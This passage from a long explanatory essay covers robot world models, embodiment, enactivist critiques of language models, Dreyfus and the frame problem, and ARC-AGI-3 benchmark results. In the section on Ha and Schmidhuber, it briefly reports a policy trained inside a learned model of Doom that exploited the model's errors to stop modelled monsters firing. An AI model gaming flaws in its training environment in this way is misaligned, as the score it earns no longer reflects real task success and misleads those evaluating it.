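2. A predictor *f* takes the code and a proposed action *a*ₜ, here one push, and computes the next code, *ẑ*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ). Early in training it might predict 25 centimetres.
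3. The robot pushes, and the new image shows the mug at 22 centimetres. The training procedure measures the error, ‖*ẑ*ₜ₊₁ − *e*(*o*ₜ₊₁)‖, and slightly adjusts the connections in the network to reduce it. After many pushes, the model correctly predicts that each one moves the mug 8 centimetres.
4. The robot can now try out pushes without moving. The model predicts that the mug will stand at 22 centimetres after one push, 14 after two and 6 after three, and that a fourth push will knock it off the table. The robot chooses three.

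The robot in this example uses its model to plan. Other systems use the model to train a policy, a program that chooses an action for each observation. The policy is run through long sequences of actions in the model and adjusted to favour those that earn a high score, so mistakes made in training don't break real mugs. In both cases, prediction errors accumulate. If the model overestimates or underestimates every push by 1 centimetre, its prediction will be wrong by 3 centimetres after three pushes. Planning robots therefore usually carry out only the first action or two, then look again and make a new plan.

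A model can predict well without having learned much. If an encoder gave every image the same code, the next code would be perfectly predictable but useless. Engineers prevent this in various ways, such as requiring a second network to rebuild the image from its code. So the designer initially chooses what the model predicts and in how much detail.

### From Craik to Dreamer

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions, which lets it try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. He compared such a model to Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, whose pulleys and levers look nothing like the sea but work in the same way in the respects that matter. In 1990 the computer scientist Richard Sutton described Dyna, a program that learned a model of a small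 maze as it explored and practised in the model between real steps.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber applied the idea to images in *World Models* (2018). One of their agents had to dodge fireballs in a version of the computer game Doom. They recorded 10,000 games of random moves, trained a world model on them, and then trained a policy entirely inside the model. The first policy found ways of moving that stopped the modelled monsters from firing, and it survived for about 2,100 time steps in the model but only about 190 in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the model's predictions more random, which made such tricks unreliable. A policy trained in this harder model survived for about 1,100 steps in the real game. An agent trained in a model thus learns whatever succeeds there, including behaviour that works only because of the model's errors.

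DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings. Its best-known result comes from the game Minecraft, where a player must gather wood, make tools and smelt iron before digging up a diamond. DreamerV3 learned to do this from its own play, without human recordings, but it received a reward for each of twelve steps that its designers had chosen.

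Dreamer 4, which Hafner and others released later that year, learned from recordings alone, without playing the real game. Its developers trained a model on about 2,500 hours of human play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions, and then let a policy practise inside it. In tests, the policy made an iron pickaxe in 29% of attempts and reached a diamond, which takes about 20,000 actions, in 0.7%. The model still predicted the effects of actions well when it received the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,500 hours, so most of what it learned about the game came from video without recorded actions.

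### Robots that learn from other people's movements

Physical robots rely even more heavily on recordings, because a robot that learns by trial and error is slow and breaks things. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) was first trained on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the codes of hidden parts of the video. Its developers then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm under human control, and used no data from the system's own attempts. In two laboratories that had supplied none of these recordings, the system planned movements to match a photograph of the desired result. When it was also given photographs of intermediate steps, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%.

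Google DeepMind's Genie (2024) learned from 30,000 hours of platform-game video, with no record of what the players did. It had to represent each change between frames with one of eight codes. The codes came to correspond to moves such as jumping or going left, and about 200 labelled examples were enough to link them to the controls of a test game. Its successor, Genie 3 (2025), generates a scene from a written description, which a person or another program can then explore for a few minutes. Genie 3 has no task of its own, and so no success rate, but DeepMind intends it partly as a place for agents to practise.

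Robot foundation models control most of the newest general-purpose robot arms. Developers train these models on many tasks, often with several kinds of robot, and then adapt them. Most take camera images and a written instruction and predict the movement a human operator would make next, but they need not predict its consequences. The company Physical Intelligence trained its model π0 (2024) on about 10,000 hours of human demonstrations. In 2025 it added a method called Recap, in which a robot also learns from its own attempts and from human corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, this more than doubled the number of tasks the robot completed in an hour. Learning from its own actions clearly helped the robot, though it first needed thousands of hours of human demonstrations.

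World models and policies now often work together. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) describes WorldSync, a world model in which robot policies practise, and compares it with an earlier one called Ctrl-World. The robots stacked cups, packed a box, placed slices of bread and collected pens. Each task had 200 to 500 demonstrations, and each robot also made some attempts of its own. After practice, the WorldSync policies succeeded 12 to 24 percentage points more often than the Ctrl-World policies. However, each success rate came from 25 trials, so the smallest difference amounts to three trials.

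Researchers also use world models to test policies before running them on a robot. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. The policy chooses an action, the model predicts the next image, the policy responds to that image, and so on to the end of the task. The model is a good tester if the success rates it predicts for a set of policies agree with their real ones, which researchers often measure by the correlation

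ρ = Corr( *S*^real, *S*^wm ).

Some models do very well by this measure. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a model predicted the outcomes of six policies, each attempting the same 90 sessions, and its predicted success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.983. But a model's predictions can correlate highly with real results and still be consistently wrong. If a model added ten percentage points to every policy's real success rate, the correlation would be exactly 1. The comparison models in *DreamTrue* (2026) made a similar error. They showed grasps succeeding when the simulator recorded that the gripper had missed, and on their fitted line, a policy that really succeeded 10% of the time appeared to succeed about 18% of the time. *DreamTrue*'s own model reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

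### Predicting a change and making one

A machine that predicts a successful grasp no matter what its gripper does seems to have learned what usually happens without learning what its own movements contribute. Goddu, Noë and Thompson had already argued in *LLMs don’t know anything* that prediction and causal knowledge differ in this way. In their example, lights on a wall turn green, yellow and red, over and over, and anyone can soon predict the next colour. But a person who knows that the lights come from the traffic signal outside also knows that closing the curtains would make them disappear and that painting the wall would not stop them changing. They call this difference-making knowledge. They cite evidence that children develop it from their own and other people's goal-directed actions, and they hold that no amount of prediction can produce it.

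In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo and colleagues draw a related contrast between passive and active generative models. A generative model can produce the data it predicts. Language models learn theirs passively, from material that others have collected. An animal learns its model while acting, so it must predict what its movements will do, and it constantly finds out when it is wrong. Its predictions also help keep it alive. According to the article's highlights, reprinted in MindBlog's *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning* (2024), this gives organisms "a core understanding and a sense of mattering". The contrast is based on active inference, a theory in which perceiving and acting both reduce the same quantity.

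In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) come close to testing both arguments experimentally. They studied four released robot models, including versions of NVIDIA's Cosmos Policy, which chooses actions and predicts how well they will turn out. Cosmos Policy succeeded 98.65% of the time on average across four sets of simulated tasks. The researchers then showed it action sequences that would work and others that would fail, and measured how often it gave a working sequence a higher value than a failing one. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would score 0.5. Cosmos Policy scored 0.49, so although it almost always completed the tasks, its predictions did not distinguish success from failure.

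Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of alternative actions in the recordings. If every starting situation comes with only one action, a model can fit the data perfectly without learning what a different action would have led to. For example, a demonstrator who lifts a cup always closes the gripper first, so a model that has seen only such recordings may learn that the cup rises when the arm rises, whether or not the gripper is closed. Similarly, someone who always watched the wall with the curtains open could predict the colours perfectly and never discover what the curtains do.

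They tried to correct this by deliberately spoiling successful demonstrations. They kept the start of each recording but changed what came later, for instance by loosening the grip or opening the hand too soon, slightly in some versions and more in others. They ran the altered movements, recorded whether each one failed, and trained the model further on the results. On the set of tasks that supplied the altered movements, the model mistook 30% of failures for successes, down from 80%, and its score for telling the two apart rose from 0.50 to 0.74. On a physical arm, mistaken predictions of success fell from 27 to 10 out of 30. However, the model now rejected 38% of the simulated movements that really worked, up from 31%, and on one other set of tasks it still did no better than guessing.

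These results support Goddu and her co-authors on one point, since near-perfect performance came with almost no grasp of what made the difference. But they count against the claim that prediction could never produce that grasp. Xu and colleagues left the model's design and training objective unchanged, so it was still only learning to predict, but it now had examples of different actions from the same starting point. Goddu could rightly answer that the researchers did the intervening and the model merely received more records. But a medical student who reads the results of drug trials also learns what the drugs do from interventions that other people made.

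Xu and colleagues compared training on fresh failures of a robot's own policy with training on the same number of failures from altered demonstrations. The gap between the values that the model gave to successes and failures was 0.124 after training on the altered demonstrations, but only 0.014 after training on the policy's own failures. Pezzulo and colleagues might instead expect a robot to learn best from its own mistakes. The model apparently benefited from failures that differed from a success in one controlled respect, regardless of who had chosen them. Acting for oneself can still be a convenient way to obtain such comparisons, as when a baby drops her spoon from a high chair ten times and lets go a little differently each time.

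The other half of the argument by Goddu and her co-authors concerns agency. They write that a map does not know the way home because it has no home to go to, and that a language model likewise performs our tasks and none of its own. The comparison suits a model that only answers questions. It fits a robot less well, because nobody reads a robot's world model, and the robot's own movements depend on it. A rat may know the way home even though the region of its brain that works as a map does not. The question is therefore whether the whole robot is an agent with somewhere to go. Better predictions don't show whether it is, and neither did Puppy's knowledge of its gaits.

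### A walking figure made of dots

Some researchers think prediction from recordings fails for a more basic reason, which is that the system has no body. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025; published in *Neuron* in April 2026) illustrates the problem with a point-light display, a picture or film of a person in which only about a dozen dots on the joints are visible. People see a human figure at once, but Google's Gemini 2.0, a language model that also accepts images, labelled the dots a constellation. Later versions recognised a body, but every model in the demonstration, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed when the picture was turned by 20 degrees.

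*Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, which used films of 158 actions by one person, such as mopping a floor or climbing a ladder, and 70 interactions between two people. For each film, the models had to choose the right description from three and describe the movement in their own words. On the films of one person, two human raters scored about 93%. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, averaged between 34% and 41% over both kinds of question, and scored between 29% and 46% on the multiple-choice questions alone. Random guessing on 158 films would usually score between 26% and 41%, so most of these multiple-choice results are hard to distinguish from guessing.

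However, the models received only eight consecutive frames of each film, at 128 by 128 pixels, which would cover about a quarter of a second at thirty frames a second. Kadambi and colleagues acknowledge that such frames may not contain enough information. Developers have since replaced the tested models.

The failures may not come from the lack of a body. A UCLA Health summary, *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'*, attributes human success with the dots to a lifetime of moving about, but it also notes that newborns, who have had no such lifetime, pass the test. Kadambi and colleagues can reply that a fetus moves in the womb, but an inherited readiness to notice moving animals would also explain the result. They also expect that more training and better designs will probably overcome the models' difficulty. *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric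 Bias in Multimodal Models* supports this with results on a related task. Given the positions of a pictured person's shoulders and hips, a vision-language model with no body correctly answered every question about how a scene looked to someone facing a different way from the viewer.

Kadambi and colleagues have a second argument, which does not depend on how well models score on the dots. They distinguish external embodiment, interaction with the physical world, from internal embodiment, the continuous monitoring and regulation of one's own internal state. Most work on robots concerns the external kind. In their view, signals from inside the body are also special because the organism has to keep them within narrow limits. The light in a room can change a thousandfold without harming anyone, but a person whose body temperature rises by five degrees may die. A thirsty person therefore sees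 a glass of water differently from someone who has just had a drink. A model has no such state to change how it sees the glass, even if it has been trained on every description of thirst.

The researchers propose giving models variables for energy, heat and arousal that change over time and affect what the models find rewarding. In one test, an agent would have to stop to rest or look for food even when this delayed its task. UCLA Health adds that the variables need not copy human biology and could track uncertainty or processing load. Marco Iacoboni, one of the senior researchers, argues there that a system without internal costs has no reason of its own to avoid overconfident mistakes.

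This is a reasonable way to build a more cautious machine. But a robot vacuum cleaner, which loses little when its battery runs out, would already pass a simple version of the test. If a programmer adds a variable called "energy" to a language model and subtracts points when it gets low, the model will learn to keep it high, and it would do the same whatever the variable was called. An internal variable matters to a system the way hunger matters to an animal only if something about the system depends on it, and the proposal doesn't explain what that would be.

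### Language models without bodies

Language models most strongly challenge the view that understanding requires a living body. They learn mainly by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in text that people have written. They have never carried furniture, yet they can explain how to get a sofa round the corner of a staircase. Enactive theorists had long expected that a machine with no stake in its surroundings would be unable to do such things.

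Tom Froese, who works in the enactive tradition, describes the resulting dilemma in *Sense-Making Reconsidered*. Either language models make sense of things without a living body, or their competence with language does not require sense-making. Adam Frank, Marcelo Gleiser and Evan Thompson wrote in *The Blind Spot* (2024) that no artificial system comes close to picking out what is relevant. Froese argues that this view drew much of its force from earlier AI systems' failures of common sense, which language models have now overcome in practice. He thinks enactivists who call the models competent but deny that they make sense of anything undermine their own claim that human thinking is bound up with lived experience. He therefore chooses the first option and calls language models a new kind of sense-maker, whose embodiment is technological.

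Both options may be less damaging than Froese suggests, or more, depending on what sense-making means. In the usual enactive sense, a language model does not make sense of things just by answering well, because a bad answer does not threaten its survival. To include the model, Froese has to broaden the definition and then explain why it still excludes Varela's ring of simple units, for which nothing is at stake. The second option is also less damaging than he claims. Birds fly by flapping their wings, even though aeroplanes fly without doing so. Human thinking could likewise depend on lived experience even if something else can produce similar sentences without it.

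Another answer is that competence with language may require sense-making by somebody, but not by the machine that displays it. *The body in language, the language beyond the body* points out that language models learn from human writing, and so from the ways people use words in practice, whereas a child learns language through her own experience. On this view, the advice about the sofa works because thousands of people have carried sofas and written about it. This explains a good deal, but it is less convincing when a model solves a problem that nobody has written about, because the model is then doing something with what it learned, even if it learned it second-hand.

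Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros accept that language models do something new but deny that the models are agents. In *Transforming Agency* (2024), they argue that an autonomous agent must produce and maintain itself through its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be a lasting source of its interactions with its environment. They say a language model fails the first two conditions because people build it and decide what counts as a good answer, and nothing it writes keeps it in existence. They say it partly fails the third because it normally waits for a prompt. They call it a "library-that-talks". Developers can run a model in a loop so that it works for hours and begins new steps without being asked, which weakens the third objection. The first two still apply, but they concern what kind of thing the model is, and someone who cares only about what it can do may ignore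 them.

Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann go further and deny that the models have language in the human sense. In *Large Models of What?* (2024) they treat language as something people do together, with bodies and with something at risk, and they think text can hold only traces of it. Their example is algospeak, the coded spelling and vocabulary people use to avoid automatic moderation on social media. Someone who wants to talk about suicide may write "unalive", because the ordinary word could get her video removed and cut her off from people she needs to reach. A language model can learn the word afterwards and could probably invent others like it on request, but it has no audience it is afraid of losing. The example shows convincingly that human speakers have something at stake, but it is weaker evidence that a speaker must have something at stake to mean anything, since a court translator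 can mean every word without caring who wins.

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), David Chalmers argues that there could in principle be a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has no senses. Such a being might do arithmetic, reason logically, and know that it exists. It would not know what red looks like, and Chalmers accepts that the lack of senses would severely limit what it could think about. He concludes that language models' lack of senses does not prove that they can't think, though he does not claim that they do. In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, Gomes and Shyam (2024) similarly argue that training a system to predict the next word places no fundamental limit on its cognition or on its words' ability to refer to things. For example, a system that had to predict the last line of a detective story would do best if it worked out who the murderer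 was.

A supporter of Chalmers can also point out how much people learn about senses they lack. Someone blind from birth can learn from other people's words, as a language model must, that orange is closer to red than to blue. An enactivist will answer that she has touched, heard and tasted things all her life, and has wanted some of them, so she already has a world to bring to those words. The case is therefore good evidence that language can extend a world, but not that it can create one.

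Chalmers and his enactive opponents could both be right about a language model that proves a theorem. The model might think about numbers even though nothing is good or bad for it. It would then think without having a perceptual world or a purpose. Birhane and McGann can accept this only if they separate thought from language as people use it. Those who hold that all thinking is a form of sense-making cannot accept it, and they would have to explain what the model is doing, if not thinking, when it produces a new and correct proof.

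## Knowing what matters in a situation

The robot that pushed a mug along a table had an easier task because its designers had reduced the scene to the mug's distance from the edge. In an ordinary kitchen, it would have to work out for itself what to attend to. The relevance problem is how to pick out what matters in a situation without first examining everything. Artificial intelligence researchers have struggled with it since the 1960s, and Hubert Dreyfus thought it showed that they had misunderstood what it is to be in a situation.

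### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described one version of the difficulty in 1969 and named it the frame problem. They wanted a robot to store true sentences about the world and use them to deduce the effects of its actions.

Suppose a kitchen robot stores 10,000 facts and moves a cup from the table to the draining board. The sentence "the cup is on the table" is now false. The tea in the cup has moved too, though the sentence "the robot moved the cup" doesn't mention it. The table is still brown and the fridge is still shut, but neither fact follows logically from that sentence. To let the robot deduce them, a programmer would have to add that moving a cup doesn't change the colour of a table or open a fridge, and so on. For 100 kinds of action and 10,000 facts, she might need close to a million such sentences, and the robot would have to work through thousands of them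 after every movement.

Logicians eventually got round this by giving the robot a default rule that a fact stays true unless a known effect of the action changes it. Early versions of the rule had absurd results. In a well-known puzzle from 1987, a program could conclude that a loaded gun had become unloaded during a wait. Later versions avoid this and work well as long as somebody has listed the effects of each action.

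But suppose the cup was holding down a paper napkin beside an open window. When the robot lifts the cup, the napkin blows on to a lit hob and catches fire. A person would simply have put a hand on the napkin. The robot has stored the facts that the napkin is paper, the window is open, the hob is lit and wind moves light things. It could have predicted the fire by combining these facts, but there are more than 400 trillion ways to choose four facts from 10,000. Discarding the irrelevant facts one at a time wouldn't help, because the robot would have to examine each of them first.

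### Rules that need further rules

Dreyfus (2007) recalls in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* that Marvin Minsky, who ran MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, expected a few million facts about objects and their functions to give a computer common sense. Dreyfus thought the main problem was knowing which facts were relevant to a given situation, rather than storing them.

Minsky proposed to group facts into "frames", descriptions of typical situations. A frame for a birthday party would include the cake and the presents but leave out the plumbing. To use this frame, a program must first recognise that the situation is a birthday party. Balloons and a crowd might be good evidence of a party, but they might also mean a sale at a car showroom. If the program needs another frame to pick out the facts that help identify the situation, it will need yet another to select that frame. Dreyfus concluded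 that the program would never reach the facts it needed. He also thought that attaching a function to each object wouldn't help, because a program that has stored "used for hammering" with "hammer" has one more fact whose relevance it must establish.

The regress arises only for a program that has to look up one rule before it can apply another. A vending machine recognises a coin by its size and weight, and it needs no further rule about when to do so, because the coin sets off the mechanism. So the argument applies only to programs that have to look up rules in this way, and it leaves open whether a machine could respond to a birthday party as directly as the vending machine responds to a coin. Dreyfus thinks people respond directly, though much more flexibly.

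Dreyfus's example is a classroom. A teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners but attends to the chalk on the blackboard. If the room gets stuffy, she opens a window. She never has to work out that writing "open windows" on the board will leave the windows shut. Dreyfus says the situation "solicits" her response, meaning it draws her to act before she has identified a reason to. She also senses whether her actions are making things better or worse. This experience changes how the next room looks to her, through what Merleau-Ponty calls the intentional arc.

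The account is harder to apply when something from outside the current activity turns out to matter. People who bet on horses normally consider a horse's age, its past races, its jockey and its competitors. But the decisive fact may be that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner, or that the horse is allergic to goldenrod. An experienced bettor recognizes that such a fact matters as soon as he hears it, and no list made beforehand could contain every such fact. Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the view that thinking is computation, admitted in 1983 that nobody had a formal method for applying a whole system of beliefs to a single question. Johannes Jaeger and colleagues have since argued that no computation could do this.

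People feel drawn to respond to different things in the same situation. Someone feels drawn to open the classroom window only if they suffer from the heat and have hands that can work the catch, and custom determines whether a pupil may open it without asking. Dreyfus inferred that a machine could learn to act intelligently in our world only if its program included a model of a body very like ours, with our needs, pleasures, pains, ways of moving and cultural background. He thought there was no realistic chance of building such a model.

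That demand concerns only the human world. Dreyfus sets aside the meaning he regards as uniquely human and discusses the significance that things have for both humans and animals. Things matter to a rabbit even though it cannot teach a class. By the same reasoning, a machine with needs very unlike ours might have a world of its own and still be very bad at teaching.

### Robots, penguins and borrowed notebooks

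By 2007 several researchers had tried to build machines that avoided Minsky's difficulties. Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, built robots in layers. In a typical design, the lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things, the next makes it wander, and a third sends it towards distant places. Every layer runs all the time and links sensors to motors by a short route, and a higher layer can override a lower one. The robot has no central description of the room to go out of date when somebody moves a chair, and relies instead on its next sensor reading. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. O'Regan and Noë later held, similarly, that the world serves as its own representation.

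Brooks's robots moved around cluttered offices in real time, unlike earlier robots that planned every step. Dreyfus called this an important advance but compared the robots to ants. The robots respond to a few features their designers have picked out, and they do not learn that a feature has begun to matter. A layered robot could steer round our napkin every day without treating it differently when the window was open. Dreyfus says Brooks had therefore sidestepped the frame problem.

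In the 1990s Brooks and Daniel Dennett tried to go from insect-level to human-level intelligence with Cog, a humanoid robot meant to speak, handle objects and look after itself. According to Dreyfus, Cog achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett told him that progress had been slower than expected and blamed a shortage of graduate students. Dreyfus's brother compared such claims of progress to a monkey climbing a tree and claiming to be on its way to the moon. Dreyfus himself blamed the assumption that human intelligence is insect intelligence with more added.

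Phil Agre and David Chapman tried to program Heidegger's idea that we encounter things through their uses. Their program Pengi played a video game in which the player and his enemies kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi picked out each thing by its role in what the player was doing, such as "the block I could kick at the enemy chasing me", whereas an ordinary program might track block 47 at row 3, column 9. Agre called these deictic representations. Different blocks filled the same role at different moments, and Pengi treated them all alike, so it didn't need to keep a record of every block on the screen.

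Dreyfus admits that Agre had understood Heidegger better than he himself had. Dreyfus had taken equipment to be a special class of objects, and he learned from Agre's program Pengi that the "for what" comes first, which here is the chance to kick. But Pengi kicks according to a fixed rule and doesn't get better with practice. Agre had decided in advance everything that could be relevant to his player, so Pengi, like Brooks's robots, never meets a case in which something new starts to matter.

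Michael Wheeler's *Reconstructing the Cognitive World* (2005) defended a less drastic break with older research. Wheeler kept representations but made them action-oriented, meaning sparse, tied to one action and centred on the agent. A robot might represent a doorway only as "turn a little to the left to get through", and discard that representation once it has passed. Wheeler also drew on Andy Clark and David Chalmers's proposal that a notebook can form part of its owner's memory. He offered a research programme that he hoped would vindicate Heidegger through working robots, whereas Dreyfus had relied on the failures of other people's robots.

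Dreyfus argued that Wheeler's robots face the frame problem as Wheeler himself had stated it. Wheeler had asked how a system finds, among all its beliefs, the ones that are relevant now, and Dreyfus's point was that the same question applies to a robot's representations. A robot that can represent a doorway as a left turn can also represent it as a draught or a place to meet people, and something has to determine which representation it uses. Putting some of the representations in a notebook doesn't change this, since the owner must still know when to look in it.

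### A landscape that learning reshapes

Dreyfus thought the neuroscientist Walter Freeman had found a mechanism that could work without such a search. Freeman recorded electrical activity from the brains of alert rabbits, including the olfactory bulb, which receives signals from the nose. When a hungry rabbit sniffs around and finds food, eating it strengthens the connections between neurons that were active together, by an amount that depends on how well the food met the rabbit's need. On later sniffs, activity spreads across the entire bulb and settles into a characteristic pattern.

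Such a pattern is an attractor, a state towards which a system moves from many starting points, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever one lets it go. The starting points that lead to an attractor make up its basin, and all the basins together form a landscape. A much simplified case shows how learning could change what a smell leads to without any rule for the rabbit to consult. Let a single number *x* describe the state of the bulb, and let it change according to

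d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³ + *b*.

When *b* is 0, the attractors are at −1 and +1, and the boundary between their basins is at 0. Suppose −1 corresponds to ignoring a smell and +1 to getting ready to eat, and a faint whiff of carrot puts *x* at −0.1. The rate of change there is about −0.1, so *x* falls to −1 and the rabbit ignores the carrot. If a few good meals raise *b* to 0.2, the rate at the same point becomes about +0.1, so *x* rises to roughly 1.1 and the rabbit gets ready to eat.

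Freeman's real attractors involve the whole bulb and are far more complicated, but they work on the principle Dreyfus wanted. Freeman found that when a rabbit learned a new smell, its patterns for all the other smells shifted slightly. He contrasted this with computer memory, where a new item is stored at its own address and the old ones stay the same. He also held that the patterns correspond to what a smell means to the rabbit, and that the brain discards the details of the stimulus once the pattern has formed. If the rabbit can't get at the carrot, its brain can jump to another attractor, which might lead the rabbit to drag the carrot away first. The attractor landscape collapses and forms again with each sniff, and Dreyfus suggests that this leaves an animal open to things at the edge of its present activity.

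Learned responses to smells are much simpler than the bettor's judgement at the racetrack. On this account, an animal responds to a change if such changes have proved significant before, but the bettor may never have heard of a quarrel like the jockey's. Dreyfus says only that the general problem "no longer seems a mystery", and these responses are weak support even for that. A critic could add that if a pattern stands for a class of smells and guides behaviour, many people would call it a representation.

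Freeman's model is also a computer program. Dreyfus knew this and welcomed it, since a digital machine can reproduce the jumps between attractors. In a note he proposes adding temporal difference learning, a method by which a program learns to predict its eventual reward and adjusts its behaviour as the prediction rises or falls. He disliked Freeman's talk of expectations and thought this method could guide the rabbit to its carrot without a picture of the goal. So in 2007 he objected to programs that search through stored descriptions, not to computation as such.

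Wheeler answered in *Cognition in Context* (2008) that saying people are always already in a context is incomplete until someone explains how a mechanism could be in one. He split the frame problem into two parts: acting flexibly within one context, and moving between an open-ended range of contexts. He assigned the first to special-purpose couplings, which respond only to what their job requires. A female cricket's ears, for example, are tuned to the song of her own species, so she doesn't have to sort through other sounds and reject them. These couplings may contain action-oriented representations without causing a frame problem, because nothing has to search for the right one. The second part requires what Wheeler called continuous reciprocal causation, in which the parts of the system influence one another so thoroughly and constantly that no part can be singled out as representing anything.

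If this reply is right, Dreyfus is right about a good deal, since processes without representations handle the harder half of the problem. But he then seems to go too far in rejecting every representation. If a process without representations can bring a person to the right context, it can presumably also call up a representation there, as when the smell of burning reminds a cook of the recipe's instruction to stir.

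### Relevance without written rules

Today's language models pick out relevant material by a method that neither man discussed. They are built on the transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017, which relies on a calculation called attention. For each word or piece of a word, the network computes lists of numbers known as a query, a key and a value. To process one word, it compares that word's query *q* with the key *k*ᵢ of every word it may consult, and gives word *i* the weight

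*w*ᵢ = exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ/√*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*),

where *d* is the length of the lists. It then adds up the values in proportion to these weights.

Suppose a model reads that the cup is holding down a napkin, the window is open and the wall is white, and must then predict what the napkin will do when somebody lifts the cup. If the scaled comparisons give "open" a score of 2, "napkin" 1 and "white" 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the open window contributes most to the prediction and the colour of the wall little. A real model makes many such comparisons in parallel and repeats them through dozens of layers.

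The queries and keys start out practically random. Training on a vast amount of text shapes them to draw on whatever helps prediction, without anyone writing a rule that windows matter to napkins. The model examines everything in the text in front of it, which is feasible because each comparison takes little computation and the hardware makes huge numbers of them at once. It doesn't search what it learned in training, because that knowledge lies in the connections every input passes through.

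The models resemble Freeman's rabbits more than Minsky's frames in this respect. Learning one thing slightly changes the response to many others, and no item is stored in a place of its own. Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed in 2020 that the attention calculation matches one step in the settling of a certain kind of attractor network. But a rabbit keeps learning from each carrot, whereas the connections in most language models stay fixed once people start using them, and new information affects a model only while it remains in the text being processed.

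A language model told about the jockey's quarrel will readily explain why it might affect the race. Defenders of Dreyfus can reply, as with the sofa, that the model learned this from people who had bodies. But that changes the argument, because human needs and culture would then explain where the model got its sense of relevance, and the model could use that sense without having such needs itself.

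### Games without instructions

A better test would give a machine something nobody has written about. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of games built for this purpose. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and may be able to press a few keys or click on a cell. The games have no instructions, words or familiar symbols. A player who can click must discover which of the 4,096 cells do anything, what the moving shapes are and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

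The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a strong human tester completed a level in *h* actions and the machine took *a*, the machine's score for that level is

*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)².

A machine that needs twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%, so the scoring rewards working out what matters over trying things at random. Later levels count for more. The foundation's statement that humans can solve every game means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

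A model's result also depends heavily on its harness, the software that passes it the game and determines what it can remember and which tools it has. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built. On another game, it scored 0% either way. Where the harness helped, people had in effect supplied the sense of what mattered, as Agre did for Pengi. The foundation therefore lists purpose-built harnesses separately from official results. One of them, Tycho, is on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* and scored 100% in July 2026, but on the easier public games.

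On the official hidden games, in a set-up without special preparation, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at the launch in March 2026, 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). GPT-6 Astra used ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer and lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects.

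Scores are higher when models can use memory features designed by their own developers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement to keeping the model's earlier reasoning and condensing long histories. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with those settings in OpenAI's own test, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. ARC Prize later added a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which allows such features, and Astra scored 99.9% on it. In a run on this harness at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

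The 99.9% result better indicates what Astra can do with all its equipment. The 62.7% result is at least as informative about the relevance problem, because under the Standard harness the model itself must decide what will be worth remembering. Astra's notes recorded objects, positions and rules in its own shorthand. One entry gave the turn number, the player's location, the direction the player faced and the fact that the player was carrying nothing. Astra apparently did well by writing representations down and reasoning from them, whereas Dreyfus held that giving representations any role had so far led nowhere.

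The jump from under 1% to over 60% in six months could partly reflect preparation for this kind of game. The Decoder noted that Anthropic had not explained Opus 5's gain and named targeted data and reinforcement learning as plausible causes. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers could train a model on large numbers of imitation games. The hidden games are deliberately different from the public ones, which limits how much such training would help, but it could still help.

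### What the scores leave untouched

The claim that a machine cannot respond intelligently to what is relevant without a detailed model of a human body and human motives now looks wrong as an engineering prediction, at least for a large range of tasks. Neither language models nor Astra had such a model, and their designers did not know in advance what would matter in the hidden games. But the games are a limited test. ARC Prize points out that their mechanics are deterministic and their goals closed-ended. Events outside the grid also cannot affect the games.

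Dreyfus also claimed that things must matter to the agent, and a machine's score is not evidence for or against this claim. He had supported it with the failures of artificial intelligence, arguing that machines could not find what was relevant because nothing was significant to them. Now that machines often do find what is relevant, the claim has to rest on his description of human and animal life. An agent might still need things to matter to it in order to have a world, even if it can win a game without that.

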